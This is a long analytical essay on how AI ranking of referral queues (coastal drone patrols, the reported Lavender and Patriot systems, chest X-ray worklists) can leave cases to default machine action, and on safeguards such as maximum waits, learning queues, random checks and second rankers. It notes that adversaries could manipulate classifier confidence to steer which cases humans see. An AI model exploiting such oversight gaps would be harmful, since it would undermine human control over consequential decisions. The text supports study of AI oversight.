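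The length of the list does not fully explain such short checks. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 3,100 hours at five minutes each. Ten analysts could complete the longer checks in roughly eight working weeks. Commanders may have wanted answers sooner, but in that case the pace they set partly caused the shortage of time. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, suggests pressure to produce targets as one likely reason for hurried checks, along with automation bias and fatigue.

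The IDF disputes this account. In a reply to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of terrorist organisations. SpaceWar reported that an IDF spokesman, Shoshani, said Lavender was not a list of people eligible for attack and that analysts had to assess the intelligence independently. The outlet found it unclear how the database differed from such a list, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target.

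The second point is about what the IDF's rules require, so it doesn't directly contradict Abraham's sources, who describe what people did. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how often they rejected one, would help settle the matter. Fortune and Truthdig add no independent support, as both rely on Abraham's investigation. The Washington Times (2024) also cautions that Abraham is not a dispassionate observer and that he had reported that Israel bombed a close friend's home.

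According to Abraham, a related system called the Gospel marked buildings instead of people. The IDF's website, as translated in the Washington Times, describes software that recommends targets to a human researcher, aiming for "a complete match" between the recommendation and the researcher's own identification. A match is good evidence only if the researcher reaches a conclusion independently, unlike the drone operator who agrees without looking properly.

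### What these cases can't settle about order

The Defense Science Board's full report and the companion manual that contains Patriot's scoring weights are classified, so some of the most useful details are unavailable. The public inquiries followed launches that killed friendly crews, so they were likely to find errors at the top of the list. A dangerous target that dropped off the bottom would have prompted an inquiry only if somebody had noticed the consequences.

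The board's figures provide a partial check on this. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, so none went unengaged because it was ranked too low. But nine missiles in 30 days is a very light load, and unless several arrived together, almost any ordering rule would have worked as well.

These accounts also describe no comparison group for Patriot or Lavender, whereas the lung cancer trial switched its alerts on and off at random. Even a complete log of one Patriot battery would show only what happened under that battery's own ordering rule, so researchers would have to simulate the effects of a different rule.

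Target lists serve a different purpose from referral queues. Lavender reportedly proposed the people it rated most highly, and Patriot's queue contains mostly tracks that the software has already labelled hostile, whereas a drone's software refers the boats it can't classify. Operators who approve too many confident recommendations might still examine doubtful pictures carefully, or they might find them harder to judge and defer to the software even more. Neither Lavender nor Patriot has one person supervising several vehicles. The Pentagon's planned software for controlling mixed groups of unmanned systems would be a closer match, but it has only been announced and has no record of use.

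## Does machine ranking hand the decision back to the machine?

Software that ranks the referral queue takes a decision back from the operator if a case expires because it was ranked too low and the operator would have overruled the default action. This can happen even if the operator works without a break and answers every case on the screen correctly.

### One error, two effects

If the software refers a case to an operator but ranks it so low that it expires, the default action applies and the software has decided the case itself.

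Suppose boat C has an unusual hull. An anomaly detector, a program that flags anything unlike what it has processed before, refers the picture to the operator. A separate program, the classifier, estimates the probability that the boat is hostile as 0.02, when it should be 0.30. The anomaly detector correctly flagged C, but the system orders the queue by value, which it calculates from the classifier's estimate. C's estimated value is therefore 2 instead of 30.

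| Classifier's estimate for C | Order by value | Answered in time | True value of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (right) | C, D, E, B, A | C, D, B | 60 |
| 0.02 (wrong) | D, E, B, A, C | D, E, B, A | 47 |

With the wrong estimate, the operator finishes the fourth case at 150 seconds. C expired at 120 seconds, so the system lets it pass without anyone having looked at it. Anyone who judged the patrol by the number of cases answered would think it had gone better than with the right estimate, because the operator answered four instead of three.

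The software would have let C pass at either estimate, so the error only removed the human check. A larger error can also make the default wrong. If the right probability were 0.80, the software should intercept C without waiting for an answer. With its estimate of 0.02, it would instead let C pass and rank it last. An answer would be worth 80 points because it would prevent that mistake, but the software would still calculate its value as 2.

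An ordering rule that ignored the classifier would give such boats a better chance. In the patrol with 20 drones, the operator can answer 144 of 300 cases an hour. If the order has nothing to do with the classifier's estimates, a misread boat has about a 48% chance of a review. If the system ranks cases by value and uses the wrong estimate, the chance is close to zero, as long as enough other cases seem more valuable. The operator can't correct the mistake, because they never open the picture. (A displayed rank may also bias the answers to cases that the operator does open, but the argument doesn't depend on that.)

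### Why a doubtful classifier can still rank well

Ranking requires less information than classifying. The software can rank C first without working out whether the boat is hostile, as long as it can work out that an answer about C is worth more than an answer about the other boats. C comes first at any estimate between 0.20 and 0.80, so the estimate could be almost a third too low or more than double the correct value and the operator would still review C. But at 0.19, D goes first and C misses its deadline by ten seconds.

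Software can also estimate its uncertainty accurately when it can't determine the answer. An estimated probability of 0.50 that boat B is hostile is useless for choosing an action, but if half of all boats like B are hostile, the estimate is correct, and so is the value calculated from it.

Much of a ranking can come from sources other than the machine's estimate of hostility. People set the losses, the boat's speed and the drone's route can give the deadline, and records of earlier reviews can give the review time. Earliest deadline first (EDF) doesn't use the hostility estimate, so even if C were misread, the operator would still answer all five boats and score the full 77 points. A scheduler that searched for the most valuable set of reviews would also keep C, because there is time for every boat and a review valued at only two points still adds to the total.

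This protection fails if the operator starts just 30 seconds late, because there is no longer time for both C and E. The scheduler drops C, with an estimated value of 2, and keeps E, with an estimated value of 12. The answers are then worth 47 instead of the 65 possible with the right estimate. Deadlines can depend on the classifier too. When the Patriot software mistook a Tornado for a missile, it also gave the crew a false deadline.

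Longer deadlines would solve the problem for these five boats. Their reviews take 240 seconds in total, so if every deadline were at least that far away, the operator could still answer C in time even if the wrong estimate put it last.

Defenders of machine ranking can also point out that other rules leave cases unanswered. First-in-first-out (FIFO) also lets C expire, and its answers are worth 35 points, compared with 47 for the value ranking with the error. When the load is above 1, some cases go to the default under any rule. The people who chose the rule, the losses and the default accepted this in advance, so arguably they made the decision.

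That last argument is weak, because they decided how to treat boats in general and none of them looked at C. The comparison with FIFO is better because it shows that a flawed ranking can still do more good than no ranking. But FIFO omits boats regardless of the classifier's estimates, so it leaves out some that were classified correctly and some that weren't. A value ranking omits the boats about which the classifier is most confident, relative to what is at stake, and these include its confident mistakes.

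### Counting the outcomes that change

How much a ranking matters varies so much between queues that it is better to measure it than to argue for a general yes or no. One way is to take a record of past referrals and note two things for each case: what the system would do after the operator's answer, and what it would do by default. Then keep the answers fixed, change the ranking, and count the cases that end differently. A case counts only if

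- the operator answers it in time under one ranking but not under the other, and
- the answer leads to a different action from the default.

Suppose the operator would call C hostile and E harmless, and would agree with the software about the other three. With the right estimate for C, the operator has C intercepted, but E expires and the system intercepts it, though it is harmless. With the wrong estimate, the operator lets E go, and C passes without the operator seeing it. The error in C's estimate therefore changes two of the five outcomes. Switching from FIFO to the threat ranking changes none, because the operator answers A, B and D under both.

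If nobody has recorded the operator's answers, probabilities can replace them. Boats A, C and E are the three that get an answer under only one of the two estimates. A perfect operator would overrule the software 5% of the time for A, 30% for C and 40% for E, so the misreading changes 0.75 outcomes on average (0.05 + 0.30 + 0.40).

The count depends on which rankings one compares. To isolate the classifier's influence, one would change only its probabilities and keep the losses, deadlines and review times fixed. Comparing the ranking with a random order would show how much the order matters overall. Both comparisons require someone to answer the expired cases afterwards, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the operator would have disagreed with the default.

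The number of cases that end differently under the two rankings depends heavily on the operator's load. Suppose unanswered cases expire quickly, the operator would overrule the default in 10% of cases, and the two rankings pick cases independently of each other and of the software's mistakes. If the operator can answer a share s of the cases, then a share 2s(1 − s) of all cases is picked by only one ranking, and a tenth of those end differently.

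| Drones | Load | Cases an hour | Share answered | Outcomes that change an hour | Share of all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.04 | 150 | 96% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 2.08 | 300 | 48% | 15 | 5.0% |
| 40 | 4.17 | 600 | 24% | 22 | 3.6% |

The share of cases whose outcome depends on the ranking is highest when the operator can answer about half of them. It is lower with 40 drones because the default settles 76% of cases under any ranking, which leaves fewer for the operator to answer, not because the operator has more control. A low share is therefore reassuring only if few cases expire. It is also misleading if the operator approves whatever the software suggests, as the analysts who used Lavender reportedly tended to do. The share would then be zero, because no ranking would change any outcome.

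Short deadlines raise the count even when the load is below 1. With eight drones and no deadlines, the operator eventually answers every case and the count is zero. With a one-minute limit on waiting, about 17% of cases expire. If the cases that expire under one ranking are unrelated to those that expire under the other, about three outcomes change every hour. With a five-minute limit, about one changes every two hours.

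The count also depends on what a vehicle does when no one answers. An answer about boat A changes the outcome 5% of the time if the software would otherwise act on its best guess, but 95% of the time if it may intercept only on a human order. If vehicles wait until they get an answer, a different ranking mostly changes how long they wait.

Shared inputs can matter more than any of these. With 20 drones, the default would be wrong in 30 of the 300 cases each hour, and the operator would answer 144 of the 300 however they were ranked. If the operator corrects every mistake they see, a ranking unrelated to the mistakes would lead to about 14 corrections, and an ideal ranking would lead to all 30. A ranking calculated from the same estimates that caused the mistakes might lead to none, if the software's confidence was high each time.

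### Confidence about unfamiliar boats

The error on C can occur even if the classifier is well calibrated overall. Suppose the classifier rates 1,000 boats as 2% likely to be hostile, and 20 of them are, so its calibration on these boats is perfect. Suppose the anomaly detector flags 50 of the 1,000, and 15 of those 50 are hostile. Then 30% of the flagged boats are hostile, compared with about 0.5% of the rest.

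The 2% estimate is right for the whole group but 15 times too low for the boats in the referral queue. A manufacturer could truthfully report excellent calibration for a system that puts every boat like C last. A useful test would therefore measure calibration only on referrals.

Lykouris and Weng distinguish uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that would remain. Boats like B might still be hostile half the time after thousands of examples, so 0.50 could be the best estimate the software will ever produce. For C, however, the software has hardly any relevant examples. A single probability doesn't show this difference, so ranking by probability alone gives the same priority to a 2% estimate based on thousands of similar boats and a 2% estimate based on almost none.

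Deception also makes past frequencies an unreliable guide. If an opponent disguised 40 more hostile boats well enough to join the 1,000 that the classifier rates at 2%, the true rate would rise to 5.8%. The classifier's estimate would stay at 2% until somebody identified enough of the new boats and retrained it. An opponent who can influence the software's confidence may also be able to influence which cases a person sees, so designers have to treat the referral rule as a possible target of attack.

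US officials and politicians have raised related concerns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". In a letter about that policy, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded military systems to cause incidents.

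Testing before deployment isn't enough if opponents adapt afterwards. The US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common the problem is. The office also asked about plans for monitoring, which is different from measuring calibration. To measure calibration, the military would have to keep comparing the software's probabilities with what the boats turned out to be.

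### Learning only from reviewed cases

The operator's answers often become training data for the software. If the software also chooses which cases the operator reviews, it learns only from cases it selected, a problem known as selective sampling. Lykouris and Weng point out that an AI model's choice of what to send for review therefore affects both its current and future predictions.

Ranking this way makes overestimates of the chance that a boat is hostile easier to discover than underestimates. Suppose the software estimates a 30% chance for a certain kind of fishing boat, when 2% would be right. These boats go to the top of the queue, and the operator soon reviews 20 of them. If the estimate were right, about six would be hostile. At the true rate, there is a 94% chance that at most one is, so the mistake quickly becomes obvious. For boats like C, the software's estimate of 2% is too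 low, and the operator reviews none of them. The software therefore receives no evidence against its estimate and puts them last again next month.

Errors that hide a case from the operator thus tend to persist, unlike errors that waste the operator's time, which tend to get corrected. More training data does not help if it all comes from the same part of the queue.

Selective sampling also distorts the system's performance record. In the 20-drone patrol where the software is confident about all 30 of its mistakes each hour, all 30 would be among the 156 cases that expired. The operator would agree with the software in all 144 cases they reviewed, and a manager who looked at those records might conclude that the software barely needed supervision.

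Information about some expired cases may arrive later, for example when police arrest a smuggler on shore. But a boat that has left the camera's view may never be identified, and even after an arrest, somebody has to connect it with a picture taken weeks earlier.

### Human judgement in US weapons policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapon systems let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The *Defense Primer* explains that this means broader human involvement in how, when, where and why the military uses a weapon, rather than manual control. The US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term that can vary between weapons and situations. A commander who approved the patrol area, the ranking rule and the default might arguably meet this standard even if nobody saw C.

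The directive's categories depend mainly on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once somebody has activated it. It is human-supervised if operators can monitor and halt its engagements.

Suppose the coastal drones carried weapons. If they could fire only on an operator's order, they would be semi-autonomous, and a low rank could prevent an attack but not cause one. If they fired unless the operator objected, the operator could in principle halt any engagement, but a low rank could remove the chance to object because the operator would not know that the boat needed attention. An unarmed drone is outside the directive, even if its ranking influences which boats a warship stops.

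The directive also requires tests to show that a weapon can complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. An expired referral provides no input, so a weapon that can't stay within those limits would seem to break the rule if it continued by default. The directive requires retesting when machine learning changes a system, which could apply to software that learns from the operator's answers.

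These requirements come from the 2023 version of the directive. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, so the wording may have changed. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action when necessary. A queue would fit that definition poorly if nobody found out what happened to the expired cases.

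US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages AI starting actions while people monitor it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the military did switch from having people start actions to having them monitor AI, an unanswered case would lead to an action instead of preventing one, so misranking a harmless boat could get it attacked.

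The software that ranks cases may not count as a weapon under current definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that broader definition, the Pentagon might have to review a ranking program even if the program never fired anything.

US allies use similarly flexible language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies how many cases a person must see.

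### The latest UN talks

No treaty settles the question either. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

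About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block new measures. The United States had reportedly suggested five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter citing Newsweek.

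The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. A crowded referral queue could make a weapon less predictable, because the same boat might get a human decision at noon but the default at 12:05, when four other pictures were waiting. It is unclear whether a future instrument would cover this kind of unpredictability.

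### A credit score that counted as a decision

European data protection law has a test closer to counting changed outcomes. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered scores calculated by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to estimate how likely a person is to meet payment commitments. A bank then decided whether to grant the loan.

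The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in legal protection. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, notes that SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically, but whether a score could be a decision was less clear. The court settled this using the German court's description of how lenders used the scores.

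A rank in a referral queue can have a similar effect, because it comes before the formal decision and sometimes determines it. The resemblance is weak near the top of the queue, where a high rank brings a case to a person without settling it. It is much stronger near the bottom of an overloaded queue, where a low rank almost always leads to the default action. This is only an analogy, because the GDPR protects personal data and does not govern military targeting.

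The ruling depends on how strongly the bank relied on the score, so the same score might not count as a decision at a bank that gave it little weight. Whether a ranking counts as a decision could likewise depend on the operator's workload. An operator with four drones and long deadlines answers every case, so the ranking affects only how long each case waits. With 20 drones, 52% of cases get no human answer, and the ranking determines which ones.

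## Safeguards against a wrong ranking

A safeguard can bring a misranked case to the operator before the case expires, or it can reveal afterwards that the ranking is faulty. Any work a safeguard requires from the operator takes time from other cases, so its value depends partly on how many reviews it displaces.

### A maximum wait

The simplest safeguard is a maximum wait, after which a case moves to the front whatever its rank. The operator does no extra reviews, but other cases wait longer.

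Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, tested this in a simulation of a Hamburg university hospital. They took the timing of X-rays and reports from 1,408 examinations and the frequency of eight findings from 600 X-rays. Two radiologists ranked the findings by urgency and put a collapsed lung first. The simulation covered 11,000 days and about a million X-rays. The simulated software missed 18% of collapsed lungs and gave false alarms for 5% of X-rays without one.

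| Average / longest time to report, in minutes | FIFO | Ranked by software | Ranked, with a maximum wait | Ranked without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 80.1 / 890 | 35.6 / 1,178 | 38.5 / 979 | 30.3 / 320 |
| Congestion | 80.5 / 916 | 45.3 / 2,018 | 47.8 / 1,357 | 35.2 / 510 |
| Fluid around the lung | 80.5 / 932 | 54.6 / 2,144 | 53.2 / 1,357 | 45.4 / 1,016 |
| Nothing abnormal | 80.2 / 940 | 113.9 / 2,093 | 114.4 / 1,412 | 131.5 / 2,087 |

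Ranking more than halved the average time for a collapsed lung. However, the longest time rose from about 15 hours to nearly 20, because the software missed some cases and sent them to the back of the queue. Setting a maximum wait reduced the longest time to about 16 hours and added only three minutes to the average.

Making the software more sensitive did not have the same effect. When it missed only 5% of collapsed lungs, it gave false alarms for 20% of the other X-rays, and the longest time rose to 1,293 minutes, probably because the cases it still missed had more false alarms ahead of them.

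Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that ranking can keep the longest times as short as under FIFO, but in their own results the longest times are 10% longer for a collapsed lung and 48% longer for congestion. No limit could make the longest wait in the whole queue shorter than it is under FIFO. The longest time for a collapsed lung comes from a single case out of about 38,000, so it is weak evidence of how common long waits are. In the preprint, Baltruschat and colleagues say that they trained the software mainly on outpatients, so it would probably make more mistakes on the hospital's own patients.

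The simulated radiologist cleared the whole list once every 24 hours, so every X-ray eventually got a report. In a referral queue, cases can expire before the operator reviews them. A five-minute limit would not help boat C, which expires after two minutes. Even a 30-second limit would be too late if the software ranked C last, because the operator would be busy with boat D until 40 seconds, and C's 90-second review would then end 10 seconds after C expired. All five boats would also reach the limit at the same time, so the limit would not give C priority over the others.

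Longer limits also fail when the operator is overloaded. With 20 drones, 25 cases arrive in the first five minutes and the operator answers 12. Under a five-minute limit, the other 13 become overdue during the next five minutes, when the operator can again answer only 12. From then on, overdue cases take up all of the operator's time, so the operator effectively answers cases in order of arrival and the ranking no longer helps. If cases last long enough to reach the limit, a misread boat then has the same 48% chance of a review as any other.

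### A reserved place for learning

Lykouris and Weng reserve a place in the queue for cases that the software has too little data on. They show why this is necessary with the example of a platform that has text posts and videos. Half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the software has no verdicts on videos yet and leaves them up. Text posts stay visible for much longer, so reviewing one can prevent more harm, and the software admits more of them to the queue. Reviewers take posts from whichever type has more waiting, so they never review a video.

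This happens even though the software assumes the highest plausible loss for each type when it decides whether to admit a post. Lykouris and Weng prove that the probability that nobody reviews any video over T periods is at least 1 − 2/T. In a simulation with 100,000 periods, nobody reviewed any of the roughly 38,000 videos that arrived.

Their solution is a learning queue that holds at most one post. The algorithm works as follows:

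1. *Classification.* The software averages the harm that reviewers found in earlier posts of the same type, counting harmless posts as negative. It removes the new post if the average is above zero.
2. *Admission.* The software calculates a plausible range for the type's true average. If the range extends clearly to both sides of zero, and the learning queue is empty, the post goes there. Otherwise it joins the ordinary queue if the loss that a review could prevent outweighs the congestion.
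3. *Scheduling.* Reviewers always take the post in the learning queue first. If there is none, they take the oldest post of the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed.
4. *Learning.* The reviewer's verdict corrects the classification if necessary and narrows the range for that type.

The range in the second step is

average ± σ × √(8 ln t / n)

where n is the number of reviewed posts of that type, t is the number of periods so far and σ (sigma) measures how much harm varies between posts. In the simulation, harm was +1 or −1, so the average for videos was 0.9, and σ was 1. After about 90 reviews, the range would no longer extend below zero. The software would then remove new videos and stop sending them to the learning queue.

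Lykouris and Weng prove that the learning queue admits no more than

38 × number of types × σ² × ln T / m²

posts on average, where m is the smallest distance between any type's average and zero, or a margin set by the designer if that is larger. With two types, σ = 1 and m = 0.5, the limit is 3,500 posts in 100,000 periods and 4,200 in a million. If one post arrives per period, learning cases fall from at most 3.5% of posts to at most 0.4%.

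They also prove a limit on how much more total loss the system incurs than an idealised one that reviews admitted posts immediately. Over a long enough period, the average extra loss grows no faster than the square root of the longest time a post stays visible. If the software decided everything, or sent everything to reviewers, the extra loss could grow in direct proportion to that time.

The number of learning reviews is hard to limit when a type's average is close to zero. Exactly half of the simulated text posts were harmful, so they kept qualifying for the learning queue, and the formula's limit was far higher than the number of posts. Boats like B, half of which are hostile, would cause the same problem. Allowing only one learning case at a time prevents a backlog, but another can enter the queue as soon as the operator clears the first. A designer could require a wider margin around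 zero (the simulation used only 0.007) or cap the share of reviews that go to learning.

Boat C might benefit, depending on how the software groups boats. If it put C in the same type as 1,000 ordinary boats, the plausible range would be narrow and C would not qualify. If it put boats flagged by the anomaly detector in a separate type with few earlier reviews, C could go straight to the operator and get an answer in time.

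The proofs also assume that reviewers are never wrong and that the average harm of each type stays the same. Smugglers who changed their methods would violate the second assumption. After enough harmless boats of one type, the software would stop sending that type to the learning queue, just when smugglers had the most reason to imitate it.

### Cautious estimates

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) addresses the same feedback problem without a separate queue. Its algorithm decides whether to accept a language model's answer or send the question to a human expert. It groups answers by the model's confidence and learns from the expert's verdicts how often each group is right. If a few lucky verdicts make a group look reliable, the algorithm might stop referring questions in that group too soon.

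To prevent that, the algorithm uses the lowest accuracy that is plausible for each group given the verdicts so far. It treats a group with no verdicts as always wrong. In a run of 100,000 questions, 20 correct answers out of 20 count as an accuracy of 50%, 100 out of 100 as 87%, and 1,000 out of 1,000 as 99%. The algorithm refers a question to the expert if the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the cost of a review plus the loss from the congestion it would cause. The expert therefore sees more questions early on, when there are few verdicts.

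Saketos and colleagues prove that the extra loss from learning these accuracies grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of questions if every group is clearly above or below the level at which referral is worthwhile. If some groups are too close to that level, the extra loss grows roughly with the square root of that number. In both cases, the extra loss per question shrinks over time.

The method was tested with two language models on two sets of maths questions and one set of medical questions, using the known answers in place of an expert. On the medical questions, the models' confidence was almost uninformative, and taking it at face value led to 20 to 65 times as much extra cost as a less cautious version of the method. On the maths questions, where confidence was more informative, taking it at face value was competitive with the standard version. The less cautious version did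 best in all six tests, with as little as a quarter of the standard version's extra cost, so too much caution also wastes the expert's time.

The algorithm decides which questions go to the expert, but not their order. A referral queue could apply the same idea by ranking boats by the highest plausible value of an answer about each one. If operators had reviewed only five boats like C, all harmless, almost any probability of hostility would still be plausible, so C would go first. But C would still go last if the software wrongly counted thousands of ordinary boats as similar to it.

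### Random checks of low-ranked cases

Both of these methods depend on the software grouping cases sensibly. Random checks don't. The operator reviews a few cases drawn at random from those that the ranking would leave unanswered. If 1% of these are misranked, the probability that n checks find at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Random checks | Probability of finding at least one misranked case | Operator time at 25 seconds each |
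|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 8 minutes |
| 100 | 63% | 42 minutes |
| 300 | 95% | 2 hours 5 minutes |

If the operator of the 20-drone patrol uses every tenth review for a random check, or about 14 an hour, reaching 300 checks takes about 21 hours. The other 130 reviews an hour follow the ranking, which leaves about 170 cases an hour in the pool for checks. A misranked boat therefore has about an 8% chance of being checked, provided its case doesn't expire first. Random checks can show that a ranker is faulty, but they are unlikely to save any one misranked boat.

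A check intended only to test the ranker can happen after the deadline. Someone else could examine saved pictures after the patrol, which would take none of the operator's time. These checks would come too late to save any boat, and some pictures might be too poor to show whether the ranking was wrong.

If 300 checks find no misranked cases, the true rate of misranking could still be almost 1% (at 95% confidence). On this patrol, that would be between one and two boats an hour.

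Designers can find errors faster by checking the most suspicious groups more often. Suppose 10% of the boats that the anomaly detector flagged but the classifier classified as harmless were misranked. Checking 20 boats from that group would give an 88% chance of finding at least one error. Some checks should still be drawn from all low-ranked boats, because the designers may have guessed wrong about where the errors are.

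Random checks can also correct the training data. If operators check one in 12 low-ranked boats at random, the software can count each checked boat as 12 when it learns from the results. This removes the bias from selective sampling but makes the estimates less stable, because a few boats have a large influence.

Lykouris and Weng object to reserving a fixed share of reviewers' time for labelling, because it can't adapt to changing arrivals and may go to waste. That is a good reason to do more checks in quiet periods. But their learning queue includes only cases flagged by the software as having too little evidence, while random checks can also find mistakes in cases it rated with high confidence.

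### A second ranker

A separate ranker can rescue a case if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. Suppose each ranker misplaces 10% of cases, and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Then

share that both misplace = 0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

If two rankers each fail on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both fail on 1% of cases, so the second ranker catches 90% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 5.5% of cases, and the second ranker catches only 45% of the first one's mistakes.

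The operator could alternate between the two lists, which requires no extra reviews but gives each list only half of the operator's time. With 20 drones, a case would have to be in about the top 24% of either list to be reviewed, instead of the top 48% of a single list. Even with a good second ranker, a case can expire if time is short. If the operator alternated between the faulty value ranking and earliest deadline first, they would reach C too late whichever list came first.

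How independent the rankers are depends on what they share, so running one model repeatedly adds little protection. Saketos and colleagues had each language model answer every question 20 times and measured its confidence by how often the answers agreed. On the medical questions, even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

Different readers can also miss the same case if they look at the same image. In the LungIMPACT trial, the software missed 55 lung cancer cases, and human reporters found nothing abnormal in 33 of them. The cancers may have been hard to see in any X-ray, or the software's results may have influenced the reporters.

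For the coastal patrol, a ranker that used radar would not be misled by glare in the camera. A ranker trained on a separate collection of boats might recognise an unusual hull missing from the first collection. A human-set rule, such as reviewing every flagged boat heading for a harbour, would not depend on the classifier's estimate. However, a smuggler could learn the rule, and the people who wrote it might have overlooked the same kinds of boats as the people who chose the training data. Two rankers can also share an error unrelated to recognition, such as a wrong deadline or a loss set too low.

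Designers can measure the correlation between the two rankers' errors by running both on the same cases and having people check the results. In 200 cases, both would fail on about two if their errors were independent and about 11 if the correlation were 0.5. These cases have to come from random checks or later reviews of expired cases. People are least likely to have reviewed the cases that both rankers place too low, so ordinary review records would make the errors look more independent than they are.

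### What the operator can see

An open queue lets the operator overrule a rank, but the operator can catch an error only if something on the screen makes the rank look doubtful. An entry showing only "C: 2% hostile" repeats the classifier's mistake. A small picture of the boat, with a note that the anomaly detector flagged it or that the estimate is based on four similar boats, would give the operator a reason to question the rank.

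The explanation also has to appear before the operator chooses a case. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* describes a system that gives radiologists a ranked list of chest X-rays and a heat map, which colours the areas that influenced the software. The heat map appears in the window where the radiologist writes the report, so it might help them judge the X-ray they have open, but it can't show them that one further down the list deserves attention.

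If the operator spent five seconds looking through the list after each 25-second review, they could complete only 120 reviews an hour instead of 144. On the eight-drone patrol, this would raise the load from 0.83 to 1, and the queue would grow without limit.

A shorter display might demand less of the operator's attention. It could show only boats whose cases are about to expire and on which the two programs disagree, as they do about C. The operator would be more likely to notice a mistake there than in a list of every waiting case, but it would leave out boats that both programs had misread.

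### Records of cases that expired unseen

A record of each expired case should include the picture, the software's estimate, the rank, the deadline and the default action. Software can save all of this without taking any of the operator's time. It needs to save the original estimate and rank, because a later version might rank the case differently and hide the mistake.

Reviewing the records takes longer. On the 20-drone patrol, at least 156 cases expire every hour. Reviewing them all afterwards at 25 seconds each would take 65 minutes, which is more than a second person could do working full time. Reviewing a random tenth would take about six and a half minutes per hour of patrol and would provide the human answers needed to estimate how many outcomes depend on the ranking.

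A running count of expired cases would be useful during the patrol as well. If the count kept rising by about 156 an hour, the commander would know that the operator was overloaded, which a list of completed reviews would not show. A second operator would raise capacity to 288 of the 300 cases an hour, which would prevent far more cases from expiring than a better ranking could.
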